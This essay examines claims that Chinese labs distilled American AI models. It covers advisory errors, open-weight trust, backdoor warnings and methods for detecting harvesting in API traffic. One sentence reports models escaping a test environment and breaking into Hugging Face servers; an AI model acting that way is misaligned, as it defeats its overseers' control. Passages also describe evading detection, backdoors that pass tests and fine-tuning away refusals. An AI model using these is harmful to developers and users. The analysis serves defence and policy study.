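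A rough calculation shows that two weeks could be enough. Anthropic's count implies that Moonshot collected 250,000 exchanges a day, so a million would take four days. If each contained 10,000 tokens, the total would be 10 billion. Huang's example of a training set was 20 trillion tokens, which is 2,000 times as many. If Moonshot needed 100 days to train on 20 trillion tokens, it could train on 10 billion in a little over an hour at the same speed. Fine-tuning runs more slowly, and a lab would repeat it, test the results and probably do some RL afterwards, but the two weeks leave time for that.

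So Xian's argument rules out the idea that Moonshot made K3 mostly from Fable, but not the agencies' claim that Moonshot used "significant" Fable data in training. It also doesn't address the older Claude models. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot has been distilling American models since at least mid-2025, and they list five Claude entries besides Fable. Moonshot had about a year to use those.

Moonshot has a better argument in Anthropic's September report, which doesn't mention Moonshot using Fable. Anthropic says in the introduction that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or a model of the related Mythos class, and that case is presumably Zhipu's. If so, Anthropic found no use of Fable in the Moonshot campaign it detected between May and July, although it owns the model and was watching Moonshot's traffic at the time. Moonshot could still have obtained Fable's answers through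 accounts that Anthropic missed, or bought them from a reseller.

OpenAI's evidence doesn't support the accusation about K3 either. The activity Johnson describes peaked in late July, after K3's launch. If Moonshot's people were behind the core of it, most of what they collected would have been for a later model.

### Mistakes in the advisory

The joint advisory says DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those 12 models existed.

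| Listed teachers | Released | Available before R1? | Available by the end of June 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | February to May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July to September 2025 | No | No |
| "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |

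OpenAI never sold models under the last two names. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025. If so, three of the 12 teacher models came out early enough to help train the original R1.

A charitable explanation is that the agencies meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek kept the old names. It updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 that August and V3.2 later in the year. Those versions could have learned from most or all of the models on the list. If so, the campaign went on well past mid-2025, and the agencies' dates are still wrong. The agencies may have listed every American model they ever linked to DeepSeek under its two best-known names.

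This matters most for the agencies' complaint that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure comes from DeepSeek's original V3 report, so at most three of the 12 listed teachers can be relevant to it. There is also a simpler explanation for why the figure misled people, which would apply even if DeepSeek had never distilled anything. Thezvi likens the mistake to comparing what DeepSeek spent on apples with what OpenAI spent on food, and thinks that DeepSeek did spend less on a like-for-like comparison, but by a much smaller margin.

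The Moonshot list has problems too. Its 18 entries include both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", two names for one Google model. They also include GPT-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI published in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence lets anyone download the model, modify it and train other models on its outputs, so using it isn't unauthorised distillation, but the advisory doesn't mention this.

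The same entry may also be a clue to the agencies' sources. A lab that runs GPT-oss-20b on its own computers sends no traffic to OpenAI, so either Moonshot used a copy on somebody else's servers or the agencies have information from inside Moonshot. If they have inside information, their unpublished evidence could be much better than their published list.

These mistakes make the advisory a poor guide to which teacher contributed to which student, which was the main thing it added to the companies' reports. They also suggest that nobody checked its lists carefully against public release dates, which is a reason to be cautious about its broader judgements, such as the claim that distillation is the "core" of these labs' strategy. The mistakes have much less bearing on whether the labs distilled American models at all, because Anthropic's counts come from its own records and don't depend on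 the advisory.

### Evidence that outsiders can't check

The researchers Shen quotes called the government's claims "political" and "reckless", and complained that officials had given no justification. This criticism is largely fair, because Anthropic and OpenAI have published totals and descriptions of methods, but not the records that would let an outsider confirm who was behind an account. According to Johnson, outside researchers reported a flaw to OpenAI in August that resembled the one OpenAI says the operators used. This makes OpenAI's description of the method more credible, but does not show whether Moonshot was involved.

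Attribution is difficult because many customers in China other than AI labs use American models through resellers. Uren describes a grey market that serves professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI labs, often at prices 70% to 90% below the official ones. Anthropic reported in February that one reseller's network mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. If Anthropic misclassified some of those requests, it would have counted ordinary programmers as part of a lab's campaign.

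Some of the traffic that did come from labs may not have been collected for training. Anthropic says Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore or Japan, and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. 林 points out that answering a customer with someone else's model is different from distillation, although Anthropic says Moonshot also kept at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning for training. If those ten days were typical and Anthropic's total includes the relayed requests, they would account for roughly 12% of Moonshot's traffic, so removing them would leave most of the count.

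Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on this accusation, and DeepSeek, which faces a similar one, did not answer a query sent outside office hours. Neither is much evidence either way. Moonshot could settle the matter fairly easily by showing an auditor where its customers' requests went. Its customers also have reason to ask, because Anthropic says the relayed material included internal code and working login credentials from several Chinese companies.

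Anthropic's counts may also be too low, since SenseTime is probably not the only lab to have bought transcripts on the grey market. Uren reports that resellers sell logs of their customers' conversations to Chinese model makers. But some resellers secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one their customers paid for, so logs sold as Claude's may contain another model's answers.

OpenAI withholds evidence for security reasons. This has some merit, because operators who knew exactly how a company had caught them would change their behaviour. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities and industry partners. That provides some check on its claims, but the partners may include other companies with the same complaint, and the authorities have already taken a side.

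### Commercial interest

American labs have a lot to gain from restrictions on their Chinese rivals. Fortune reports that K3 arrived just as businesses were questioning what they pay for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Axios reports that American labs lobby against open-weight models they see as a threat. Ball publicly criticized K3 partly on the grounds that open-weight models reduce the return on building frontier ones. A strong free model would have that effect whether or not its developer had distilled anything, so people who share Ball's concern have a reason to welcome restrictions on K3 even if Moonshot did nothing wrong.

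Anthropic is open about its commercial interest. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat research, told Bloomberg that unauthorised distillation lets competitors shorten their research and charge less. Losing money to a rival is a normal motive for making accusations and doesn't make them false.

Self-interest could still lead a company to exaggerate, so it helps to check what the companies said when it didn't suit them. OpenAI admitted that it could not connect all of the July activity to Moonshot. Anthropic did not back up the government's claim about Fable and K3, though it would have gained from doing so. Companies making up a case would probably have been less careful. The companies' counts therefore deserve more trust than their broader claims about how far China's progress depends on them, because self-interest can more easily affect those judgements.

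The government's motives are harder to separate from trade policy. In mid-June, Reuters reported that officials planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List. Uren says the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Whether a lab faces penalties may therefore depend as much on trade relations as on the evidence against it.

### Double standards

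Critics also say the American labs do the same things. Klein acknowledged that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended distillation as a way of learning, but said companies should answer for breaches of privacy or contract. The accusers reply that they object only to distillation without permission, which is a good answer as long as they don't do it themselves. That is in some doubt, because Rawat and colleagues suspect that most leading models may already have been distilled from one another.

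Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers also benefit from Chinese work by building products on Chinese open models. This use differs from the disputed distillation because Chinese labs permit it by publishing their weights under open licences, whereas Anthropic forbids its customers to train competing models. Still, American developers choose these models even though they have domestic alternatives, which counts against the idea that Chinese labs only copy.

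The charge of hypocrisy is strongest on training data. Thousands of authors accused Anthropic of downloading pirated books in bulk to train its models. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic can answer that it paid, and that a judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use under American copyright law. The judge objected to how Anthropic had acquired the pirated copies.

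That answer also helps the Chinese labs. If a developer may learn from an author's book without permission, it is hard to see why learning from a chatbot's answers should be "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property", as State Department official Jacob Helberg called Moonshot's conduct. The experts quoted by Shen say a model's output isn't copyrighted, and Anthropic's own terms give the customer ownership of it. The remaining complaint is that the labs got the outputs through false accounts, from a service that Anthropic doesn't offer in China, and in breach of terms that forbid training a competitor. This accusation is narrower than "theft" but much harder to dismiss, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic having treated authors well.

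## Two views of what publishing weights and training code does for trust

Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June 2026 and published the weights three days later. Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that the model has 753 billion weights and an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. The evaluator Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 51, according to *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*. Only four models scored higher, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, and the highest score was 60.

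Some developers were more interested in how Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* mentions that Z.ai uses slime, a "very popular" RL framework that anyone can download. ComputeLeap, a site for developers, argued that slime mattered more than the benchmark scores because Z.ai had published the same software it uses in production. It compared this to a carmaker releasing "the entire assembly line" along with the car.

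Part of this holds up, since Z.ai does say that it built slime and trains its models with it. But slime wasn't new with GLM-5.2. In the repository for an earlier model, *GLM-5*, Z.ai says it developed slime because RL on large models was inefficient. The assembly line comparison also fits in another way, because an assembly line needs parts. In model training, the parts are the base model, the example answers and the RL tasks, and slime doesn't supply the ones Z.ai used.

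### The case for trusting published models more

A working public framework is evidence that a lab can train strong models itself. A lab that only copied a rival's answers could manage with SFT, which needs much simpler software than RL on a model of this size. Other developers can also run slime to check whether it works, so they don't have to rely only on Z.ai's claims about its engineering. Lawfare reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks people overstate distillation and that it is becoming less important as training methods change. If he is right, outsiders can now learn more from a lab's RL software about where its models' abilities come from than they could when R1 came out.

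ComputeLeap adds that Z.ai ran a step called "Online Preference Distillation" in about two days. The name is almost certainly a mistake for on-policy distillation. That method doesn't work through a text-only interface, so the teacher was probably one of Z.ai's own models or another open one. This is modest evidence in Z.ai's favour, because it concerns only one training step.

Supporters of openness also argue that outsiders can study and improve what a lab publishes. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. TMTPost's *指控蒸馏的这一周，美国公司在 Kimi 上炼丹* describes an American healthcare company, actAVA, that trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 further on medical work and says its version beats leading American models on five of six sets of medical tests. This shows that outsiders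 can adapt a model to a new purpose, which is easier than finding a fault that its developer has hidden.

Privacy is a more practical advantage. A company that runs the weights on its own servers doesn't have to send its customers' messages to the developer. This matters especially to Moonshot's customers if, as Anthropic says, Moonshot relayed their requests to Claude. But large models are hard to run. AI News' *Chinese open-weight models are cheap. Washington is deciding what that costs* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes and that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to serve it, so most businesses will rent the model from a cloud company. They still avoid sending data to Moonshot, but they have to trust the cloud company with it instead.

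Closed American models offer less to inspect. Customers can't examine the weights of Claude or GPT, and the developers can change a hosted model at any time, while a downloaded file stays the same. American labs also tend to hide reasoning traces. Thezvi quotes an early user who thought K3 lied a little but didn't mind, because K3 shows its reasoning. Showing the reasoning is an advantage as long as that reasoning is what led to the answer.

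Keeping a model closed does not guarantee that its developer can control it. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that a Chinese open model then helped with the defence. Stout argues that models people can run locally and audit may be the only affordable way to give billions of devices basic protection, such as detecting phishing. This argument is about access to defensive tools, and it holds only if users have good reason to think the model contains nothing malicious.

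### The case against

The main objection is that slime's code would look the same whether Z.ai had started from examples from its own staff or from Claude's reasoning traces. This is close to the actual dispute, since Anthropic says Z.ai's operators were collecting Claude's traces in June, when developers were praising slime.

Weights are even harder to read than code. A programmer can search ordinary software for a line that sends passwords to a stranger, but GLM-5.2's weights are a 1.51-terabyte list of numbers, and no single number corresponds to a habit or an intention. According to AI News, fine-tuning can also leave a model with biases that inspecting its licence would not reveal. An article in Just Security warns that a model could write secure code for most people but insert weaknesses for particular organisations, and that safety tests often miss such backdoors.

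According to Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*, the security company HiddenLayer analysed DeepSeek's R1 and found no backdoor tied to a particular country. HiddenLayer could do this only because DeepSeek had published the weights. The result is somewhat reassuring about R1, but it leaves a good deal of doubt if backdoors are as hard to detect as the Just Security article suggests.

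Companies that download a model may not inspect it at all. War on the Rocks warns that companies building on Chinese models without checking them inherit any weaknesses or backdoors in those models. It cites a count by the security company Protect AI of more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. That count isn't limited to Chinese models, which is a reason to check every download. It also shows that outsiders can find some problems on a large scale, although malicious code in a file is much easier to spot than harmful behavior encoded in the weights.

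A lab also chooses what to publish. Willison notes that Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 but not those of GLM-5V-Turbo, a model that handles images. The Chinese government may also limit that choice. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect it to let labs release basic models freely, but to review the strongest ones and to keep the most sensitive inside China. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, thinks Chinese companies give weights away to sell the services around them and make foreign customers dependent. On this view, publishing weights is a business decision, not evidence of candour.

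Faults in open weights are also hard to correct. If someone finds a dangerous fault in Claude, Anthropic can fix the version its customers use. Z.ai can publish a corrected GLM-5.2, but each organisation with the old file keeps the fault until it hears about the correction and installs it. The file changes only when its user replaces it, which also protects users from unannounced changes.

### The argument over backdoor warnings

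In July 2026 Dean Ball of OpenAI started a public argument about how the US government might exploit this uncertainty. In a post about Kimi K3, which thezvi reproduces in full, he guessed that the Trump administration would decide its "best strategy" was to make Chinese open models legally risky to use, without banning them. An agency such as the Federal Reserve could announce that "there may be backdoors in Chinese AI models", a warning that he wrote "needn't be that well justified", and regulated firms would avoid them.

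David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said he couldn't tell whether Ball was confessing to a strategy or predicting one. AI News reports that Sacks thought the strategy was unacceptable either way. Stout said the policy Ball described was protectionism without the usual burden of proof.

TMTPost reports that less than 48 hours later, Ball wrote that he was trying "to describe what I believe will happen, not advocate for anything". His original text mostly supports this. The passage opens with "I would guess" and closes with his assumption that the administration will do "some version of this". But he also discusses how much legal risk would be too much, since cloud companies might stop hosting Chinese models and drive startups to less reliable ones. People could easily read that as advice. TMTPost still overstates his position when it presents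 him as telling the government that it needs no evidence.

Ball's forecast had some basis. He told Sacks that several departments, NASA and Congress had already blocked their employees from using Chinese AI without good reason. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, replied that a law passed in 2026 restricted only some uses of DeepSeek and allowed waivers. Both men could be right, because an agency can block more than the law requires. AI News, citing Axios, reports that officials had also considered an advisory about Chinese labs in 2025, and an order that would have made American companies liable for breaches if they used Chinese models. Other officials stopped both measures because they feared stifling innovation.

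A warning that a model "may" contain a backdoor is of limited use because the same is true of almost any large model, including American ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which objects to simple stories about Chinese AI, grants that backdoors are possible. A bank can do little with such a warning unless it includes the model's name and the evidence, or at least a test the bank can run. But regulators can't reasonably wait for proof if a competent developer could hide a backdoor from them. Thezvi thinks established companies in sensitive industries already have reason to be wary, whatever the government announces. That seems right for their most sensitive work, but much less so for a task such as summarising restaurant reviews.

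### The House chairs' report

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a fuller official case against relying on Chinese open models. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei's and ZTE's equipment. The chairmen think models are harder to trace than the equipment, because anyone can download, adapt and rename one.

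They examined three American companies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the details:

| Company | What it uses | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, on servers in the US | About 80,000 customer interactions and 250,000 summaries a day |
| Anysphere | A Moonshot model, as the base for Composer 2 in its Cursor coding tool | Its flagship model |
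| DoorDash | 25 families of Chinese models | At least $5,000 in running costs for each |

Chinese models also made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Airbnb says it relies overwhelmingly on American models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. DoorDash told the committees that it might need six months to replace one embedded model but could move most other uses almost immediately. For DoorDash, at least, replacing Chinese models would be far easier than replacing a phone network.

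Anysphere's case has the most to do with trust. When the American company launched Composer 2 in March, it didn't say that the model came from Kimi, whose weights Moonshot had published. TMTPost reports that within a day a developer found the name of a Kimi model in data that Cursor's service had returned, and a co-founder later called the omission "a miss". The developer didn't have to examine the model to discover the connection.

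The chairmen warn that Chinese models' behaviour "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". They also report that, for about $4,400, testers cut the rate at which Z.ai's newest model refused dangerous requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. This is a serious risk, but it comes from publishing a capable model's weights and applies to American models too. The chairmen nevertheless want the United States to build more open models. Their position makes sense if they think American models are less likely to contain backdoors and the risk of misuse is worth accepting.

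Smalley counts 12 recommendations (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The most restrictive would ban Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the ban on federal use would allow narrow waivers. The Department of Homeland Security had already taken a smaller step in October by ordering civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology off their systems (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). A ban on private downloads would be much harder to enforce. Stout notes that even putting a lab on the Entity List doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models.

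The chairmen also want a provenance standard and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. Such a list would have shown that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. It would show that Kimi was trained on Claude's answers only if it covered training data as well as base models, and if Moonshot filled it in honestly.

### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters of openness mostly accept that a published model could hide something, and the House chairmen see enough value in open models to want American ones. Much of what still divides them comes down to questions that someone could test:

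- **Can a lab match GLM-5.2 using slime and no rival's outputs?** If an independent team came close with its own base model, data and tasks, Z.ai's account of its progress would be much more believable. A large shortfall would be harder to interpret, since the team might simply have worse data.
- **Does having the weights help outsiders find a backdoor?** Researchers could plant backdoors in some models and leave others clean, then give one group of testers the weights and another only a paid interface. If both groups did equally badly, publishing weights would add little to safety. A separate article in Just Security maintains that backdoors are measurable and proposes common standards for models from every country, while the chairmen doubt that ordinary tests are enough.
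- **Do corrections reach the people who need them?** Someone could publish a fix for a known fault and count how many of the copies in use still had it six months later.
- **Do Chinese models behave worse than American ones of similar ability and openness?** If they don't, a bar based on nationality would exclude some safe models and let in some unsafe ones.

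## Detecting distillation from accounts and traffic

Slime's code can't show whether Z.ai trained on Claude's reasoning traces, but Anthropic can check its own records. A developer that sells access to a model knows how each account paid and which network addresses it used. It usually has the text of the requests too, although agreements with some business customers limit what it keeps. A lab needs thousands or millions of outputs to train on, so collecting them leaves many records.

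### What investigators look for

Every common warning sign also has an explanation that doesn't involve distillation. The examples below come from Anthropic's reports, except the one about new accounts, which comes from NSA, CISA and FBI advice to developers.

| Signal | Example | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payments and timing | DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times | An employer pays for its whole staff and runs jobs overnight |
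| Disguised accounts | Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and relays through home internet connections | Ordinary programmers in China buy access from a reseller |
| Maximum use from the start | A new account reaches its usage limit immediately | A business moves an existing product to a new supplier |
| Repeated prompts | Hundreds of accounts send variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times | An app adds the same instructions to every customer's question |
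| Requests for reasoning | Each request tells the model to write out its reasoning before it answers | A student wants to follow a proof |
| A sudden change of model | MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours | A heavy user wants the best model available |

The agencies also suggest comparing an account's usage with its subscription. If an account on a personal plan sends as many requests as a small company, a team is probably sharing it. But eSecurity Planet points out that large business customers can produce some of the same signals, so high volume alone doesn't show that anyone is distilling.

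Low volume per account doesn't rule out distillation either. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, about 3,500 accounts each sent roughly 850 exchanges a day. The accounts that Moonshot used to relay its customers' requests to Claude averaged fewer than six a day. A programmer with a coding agent can easily send more than that in an hour. A limit on each account's usage might have slowed Alibaba, but it would not have affected Moonshot's relay.

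### Judging requests in bulk

The text of a single request rarely helps much in detecting distillation. One prompt that Anthropic gives as typical asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back up its findings with complete reasoning. Many honest customers want the same thing. The Frontier Model Forum lists three ways to collect reasoning: asking a model to show its working, to criticise someone else's, or to explain how it grades answers. The Forum says all three have harmless uses, which makes detection "a significant technical challenge".

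Anthropic has built classifiers to detect distillation. A developer can train a classifier on examples of past harvesting and ordinary use to score each new request or account. Anthropic says it blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident that they belong to a distillation campaign, but it gives no error rates. A classifier trained on old prompts may miss new ones.

Another approach needs no examples of harvesting. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare a large batch of incoming requests with a sample of normal traffic. They first turn each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that they can measure how similar any two requests are. If $X$ is the normal sample and $Y$ the incoming batch, the score is

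$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(X,X) + \bar{k}(Y,Y) - 2\,\bar{k}(X,Y)$$

where $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity between pairs of requests. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. The score is about zero when both batches come from the same mix of customers.

Suppose normal requests have an average similarity of 0.5 to one another. A harvester's requests share a template, so their average similarity is 0.9, and the average similarity between the two kinds is 0.4. A batch of only the harvester's requests then scores 0.5 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.6. If the harvester supplies a fraction $\rho$ of the batch, the expected score is $\rho^2 \times 0.6$. At 5% that is 0.0015, so mixing each harvesting request with 19 normal ones reduces the expected score by a factor of 400. Combining distillation traffic with other customers' requests, as Anthropic says one reseller's network did, therefore makes the distillation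 harder to detect.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 pairings of harvesting and normal traffic, in batches of 1,500 requests:

| Harvester's share of the batch | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

One competing method caught more of the 5% batches (70.5%) but also flagged 14.2% of the normal ones, which would overwhelm investigators with false alarms.

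Real traffic is probably harder to sort. In most of the pairings, the normal requests came from a single narrow source, such as film reviews or news stories, whereas a commercial model gets requests about almost everything. The method did worst when the harvester's text resembled normal requests, so a lab collecting coding examples would be harder to spot among customers who mostly write code. The method also flags a whole batch without identifying the requests responsible, so someone still has to find the accounts.

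### Why most flagged accounts could be innocent

Harvesters are a small minority of customers, so even an accurate test can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, 5,000 of them run by harvesters, and its test catches 95% of the harvesters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The test would flag 4,750 harvester accounts and 9,950 innocent ones.

| | Harvesters | Other customers |
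|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,750 | 9,950 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 985,050 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 |

The test flags 14,700 accounts, but only 32% of them are being used for distillation. Banning them all would cut off about two honest customers for every account used for distillation. OpenAI now bans tens of thousands of accounts in some weeks, so a ban of this size is realistic.

Investigators can do much better by looking for linked accounts. Suppose that all the accounts in the example fall into groups of ten that share a payment method, and that harvesters and honest customers never share a group. The developer investigates a group only if the test flags at least three of its members. Nearly all of the 500 harvesting groups reach that threshold. If the errors are independent, only about one in 8,800 honest groups does, or about 11 of the 99,500. Roughly 98% of the groups investigated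 are therefore harvesting groups. Even if the test caught only half of the harvesting accounts, the developer would still find about 95% of the harvesting groups.

In practice the errors are correlated. If a company has ten accounts that all run the same data-labelling job, a test that wrongly flags one will probably flag the rest. Accounts that share payment details may also have different operators, because resellers put harvesters and honest customers behind the same details. A developer therefore needs several kinds of evidence linking the accounts, and some idea of what the group is doing, before it bans anyone.

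### From a group of accounts to a named lab

Links between accounts suggest that one operator controls them, but the operator could be a reseller. Anthropic says it connected groups of accounts to labs using network addresses, request metadata (information attached to a request other than its text) and details of the operators' infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own services. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. If Anthropic has described these matches accurately, they are much stronger evidence than similar prompts or suspicious timing, which many users could produce.

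Attribution is harder when several customers share an account. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one, and some accounts there also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic found a similar problem while investigating biological research. One account had produced a grant application for work on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. The account was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

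So Anthropic sometimes has to attribute individual requests to labs. Alibaba added a fixed prompt to each of its requests to make Claude write out its reasoning, which may have helped Anthropic tell them apart from other requests in the same pool. If Anthropic assigned some requests to the wrong lab, its figures for individual labs could be wrong even if its total across all labs was right.

### How developers try to keep harvesters out

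Banning accounts one at a time doesn't work well. Just Security reports that replacements appeared within hours. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and ban the whole group at once. Alibaba's second pool shows that a lab can continue even after a group ban, but it has to pay for new accounts, and if the same prompts reappear in another pool within hours, investigators can connect the two.

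Identity checks make new accounts harder to get. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, which it said people exploited most often. By September it could require identification from users who showed signs of reselling Claude or working from an unsupported country, and it banned those who failed to provide it. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use, and that their efforts to stop misuse have had "mixed success". Checking only suspicious accounts seems a sensible compromise, although it relies on imperfect signals to identify them.

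Developers can also make outputs less useful to distillers. Claude summarises its reasoning before a customer sees it, and Anthropic and OpenAI encrypt the full version. Operators got around the encryption without breaking it. Johnson reports that OpenAI fixed a bug that let users carry encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and read it there. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning. That may inconvenience honest developers who trim long conversations to save money. The US agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers.

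OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on 23 July that technology could help solve the distillation problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). The campaign that OpenAI later linked partly to Moonshot surged over the next two days. Since then, OpenAI has almost eliminated successful extraction of reasoning in its own tests. Brockman's optimism therefore looks justified for hidden reasoning, at least against the methods OpenAI tested, but less so for ordinary answers, which a developer has to show its customers.

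### Sharing information between companies

A lab can spread its requests across several developers and cloud services so that each sees only a small part of the campaign. The NSA, CISA and FBI add that some routing services, which pass requests on to several models, automatically remove user information. The developer then can't link the accounts by itself, but the routing service might be able to. The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud companies and routing services to compare their records.

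Anthropic already shares technical indicators, such as suspicious network addresses, with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI found that other companies' models had the same weakness that the July operators exploited, and shared information about the incident with the Frontier Model Forum. Sharing information about a weakness seems especially useful because other developers can fix it without deciding which lab was responsible.

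Competition law may limit what companies share with each other. The Slop News' *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft* reports, citing unnamed people, that the companies are unsure what antitrust guidance allows them to share. Sharing lists of fraudulent accounts seems fairly easy to defend, but an agreement among rivals about which customers to refuse would be legally riskier. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly flags a network address and three others block it, the customer loses access to all four, and the matching blocks can look like independent confirmation.

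### What the logs can prove

Anthropic states its attributions more firmly than OpenAI does. It attributes each campaign to a lab with "high confidence", a phrase that in intelligence work describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. OpenAI called the July activity "consistent with adversarial distillation" and linked only the core of that activity to people working for Moonshot. It had been more definite in February, when it told the House committee on China that DeepSeek's employees had written code to access American models. The difference between the companies may reflect the evidence in each case as much as their habits.

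Anthropic is less certain about what the labs did with the outputs. It writes that Zhipu "likely" used them throughout its training pipeline, and that Xiaomi "may have" offered a free trial to collect material for distillation. It names particular released models only for Alibaba, and it doesn't explain how it knows.

Traffic records normally show that a lab collected outputs, but not that it trained on them. The lab could have sent the same requests to run a benchmark or to answer its own customers. A prompt that makes Claude put its reasoning in a fixed format suggests training, since that format is convenient for supervised fine-tuning, but the training happens on the lab's computers, where the API provider can't observe it.

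Sometimes a lab reveals more by using the model for its engineering work. Anthropic says SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline, then launch and monitor the training runs. If so, Anthropic may have direct evidence that SenseTime trained a model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic would still need to know whether SenseTime released that model and how much the outputs improved it.

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust because the logs contain private conversations, so Anthropic can't simply publish them. It could let an independent auditor examine a sample under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could check how often unrelated customers were included in a lab's count and whether the metadata matches the named employees. This would settle much of the argument over who collected the outputs.

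### Resold transcripts

A lab can also buy transcripts of other people's conversations with a model, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, without sending the model any requests itself. Resellers, third-party apps and routing services can all save and sell these transcripts.

These sales defeat most of the methods above. When a programmer uses a reseller's access to Claude to fix a bug, the request is genuine, so it doesn't follow a harvester's template, and the programmer may never ask for Claude's reasoning. Anthropic might notice the reseller's accounts, but nothing in their traffic would identify the lab that buys the conversation a month later. If a legitimate app sells the transcripts, there may be no fake account to find.

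Anthropic says a MiniMax shell company runs the reselling service. That would make the arrangement a little easier to trace, because an investigator who uncovered the ownership could connect the accounts to the lab. But the requests come from the service's customers, and the number of requests doesn't show how many conversations MiniMax kept for training.

Better classifiers will reveal little about how much material labs buy from resellers. Action against resellers would reduce the supply. Showing only a summary of the model's reasoning also helps, because it limits what a transcript contains, no matter who buys it.

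## Detecting distillation from the finished model

A lab that buys Claude transcripts from a reseller may leave no trace in Anthropic's logs, but if it publishes the weights of a model trained on them, anyone can look for signs of the teacher in the model itself. With the weights, they can compute the probability the model gives to every token of any text, including text that another model wrote. Researchers have built tests on these probabilities that work even if the teacher's owner never planted a watermark. The tests are much better than the clues people usually share online, but they do worst with teachers that hide their reasoning, as Claude and GPT do.

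### Names, phrases and style

The best-known clue is a model that gives the wrong name. Users have repeatedly reported that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 called themselves Claude, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, which summarises an article by Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim. Developers normally teach a model its name during fine-tuning or put it in instructions hidden from the user. If they do this badly, the name it gives depends on the rest of its training data, and many web pages now show a chatbot introducing itself as Claude or ChatGPT. A model can therefore call itself ChatGPT even if its developer never sent OpenAI a request.

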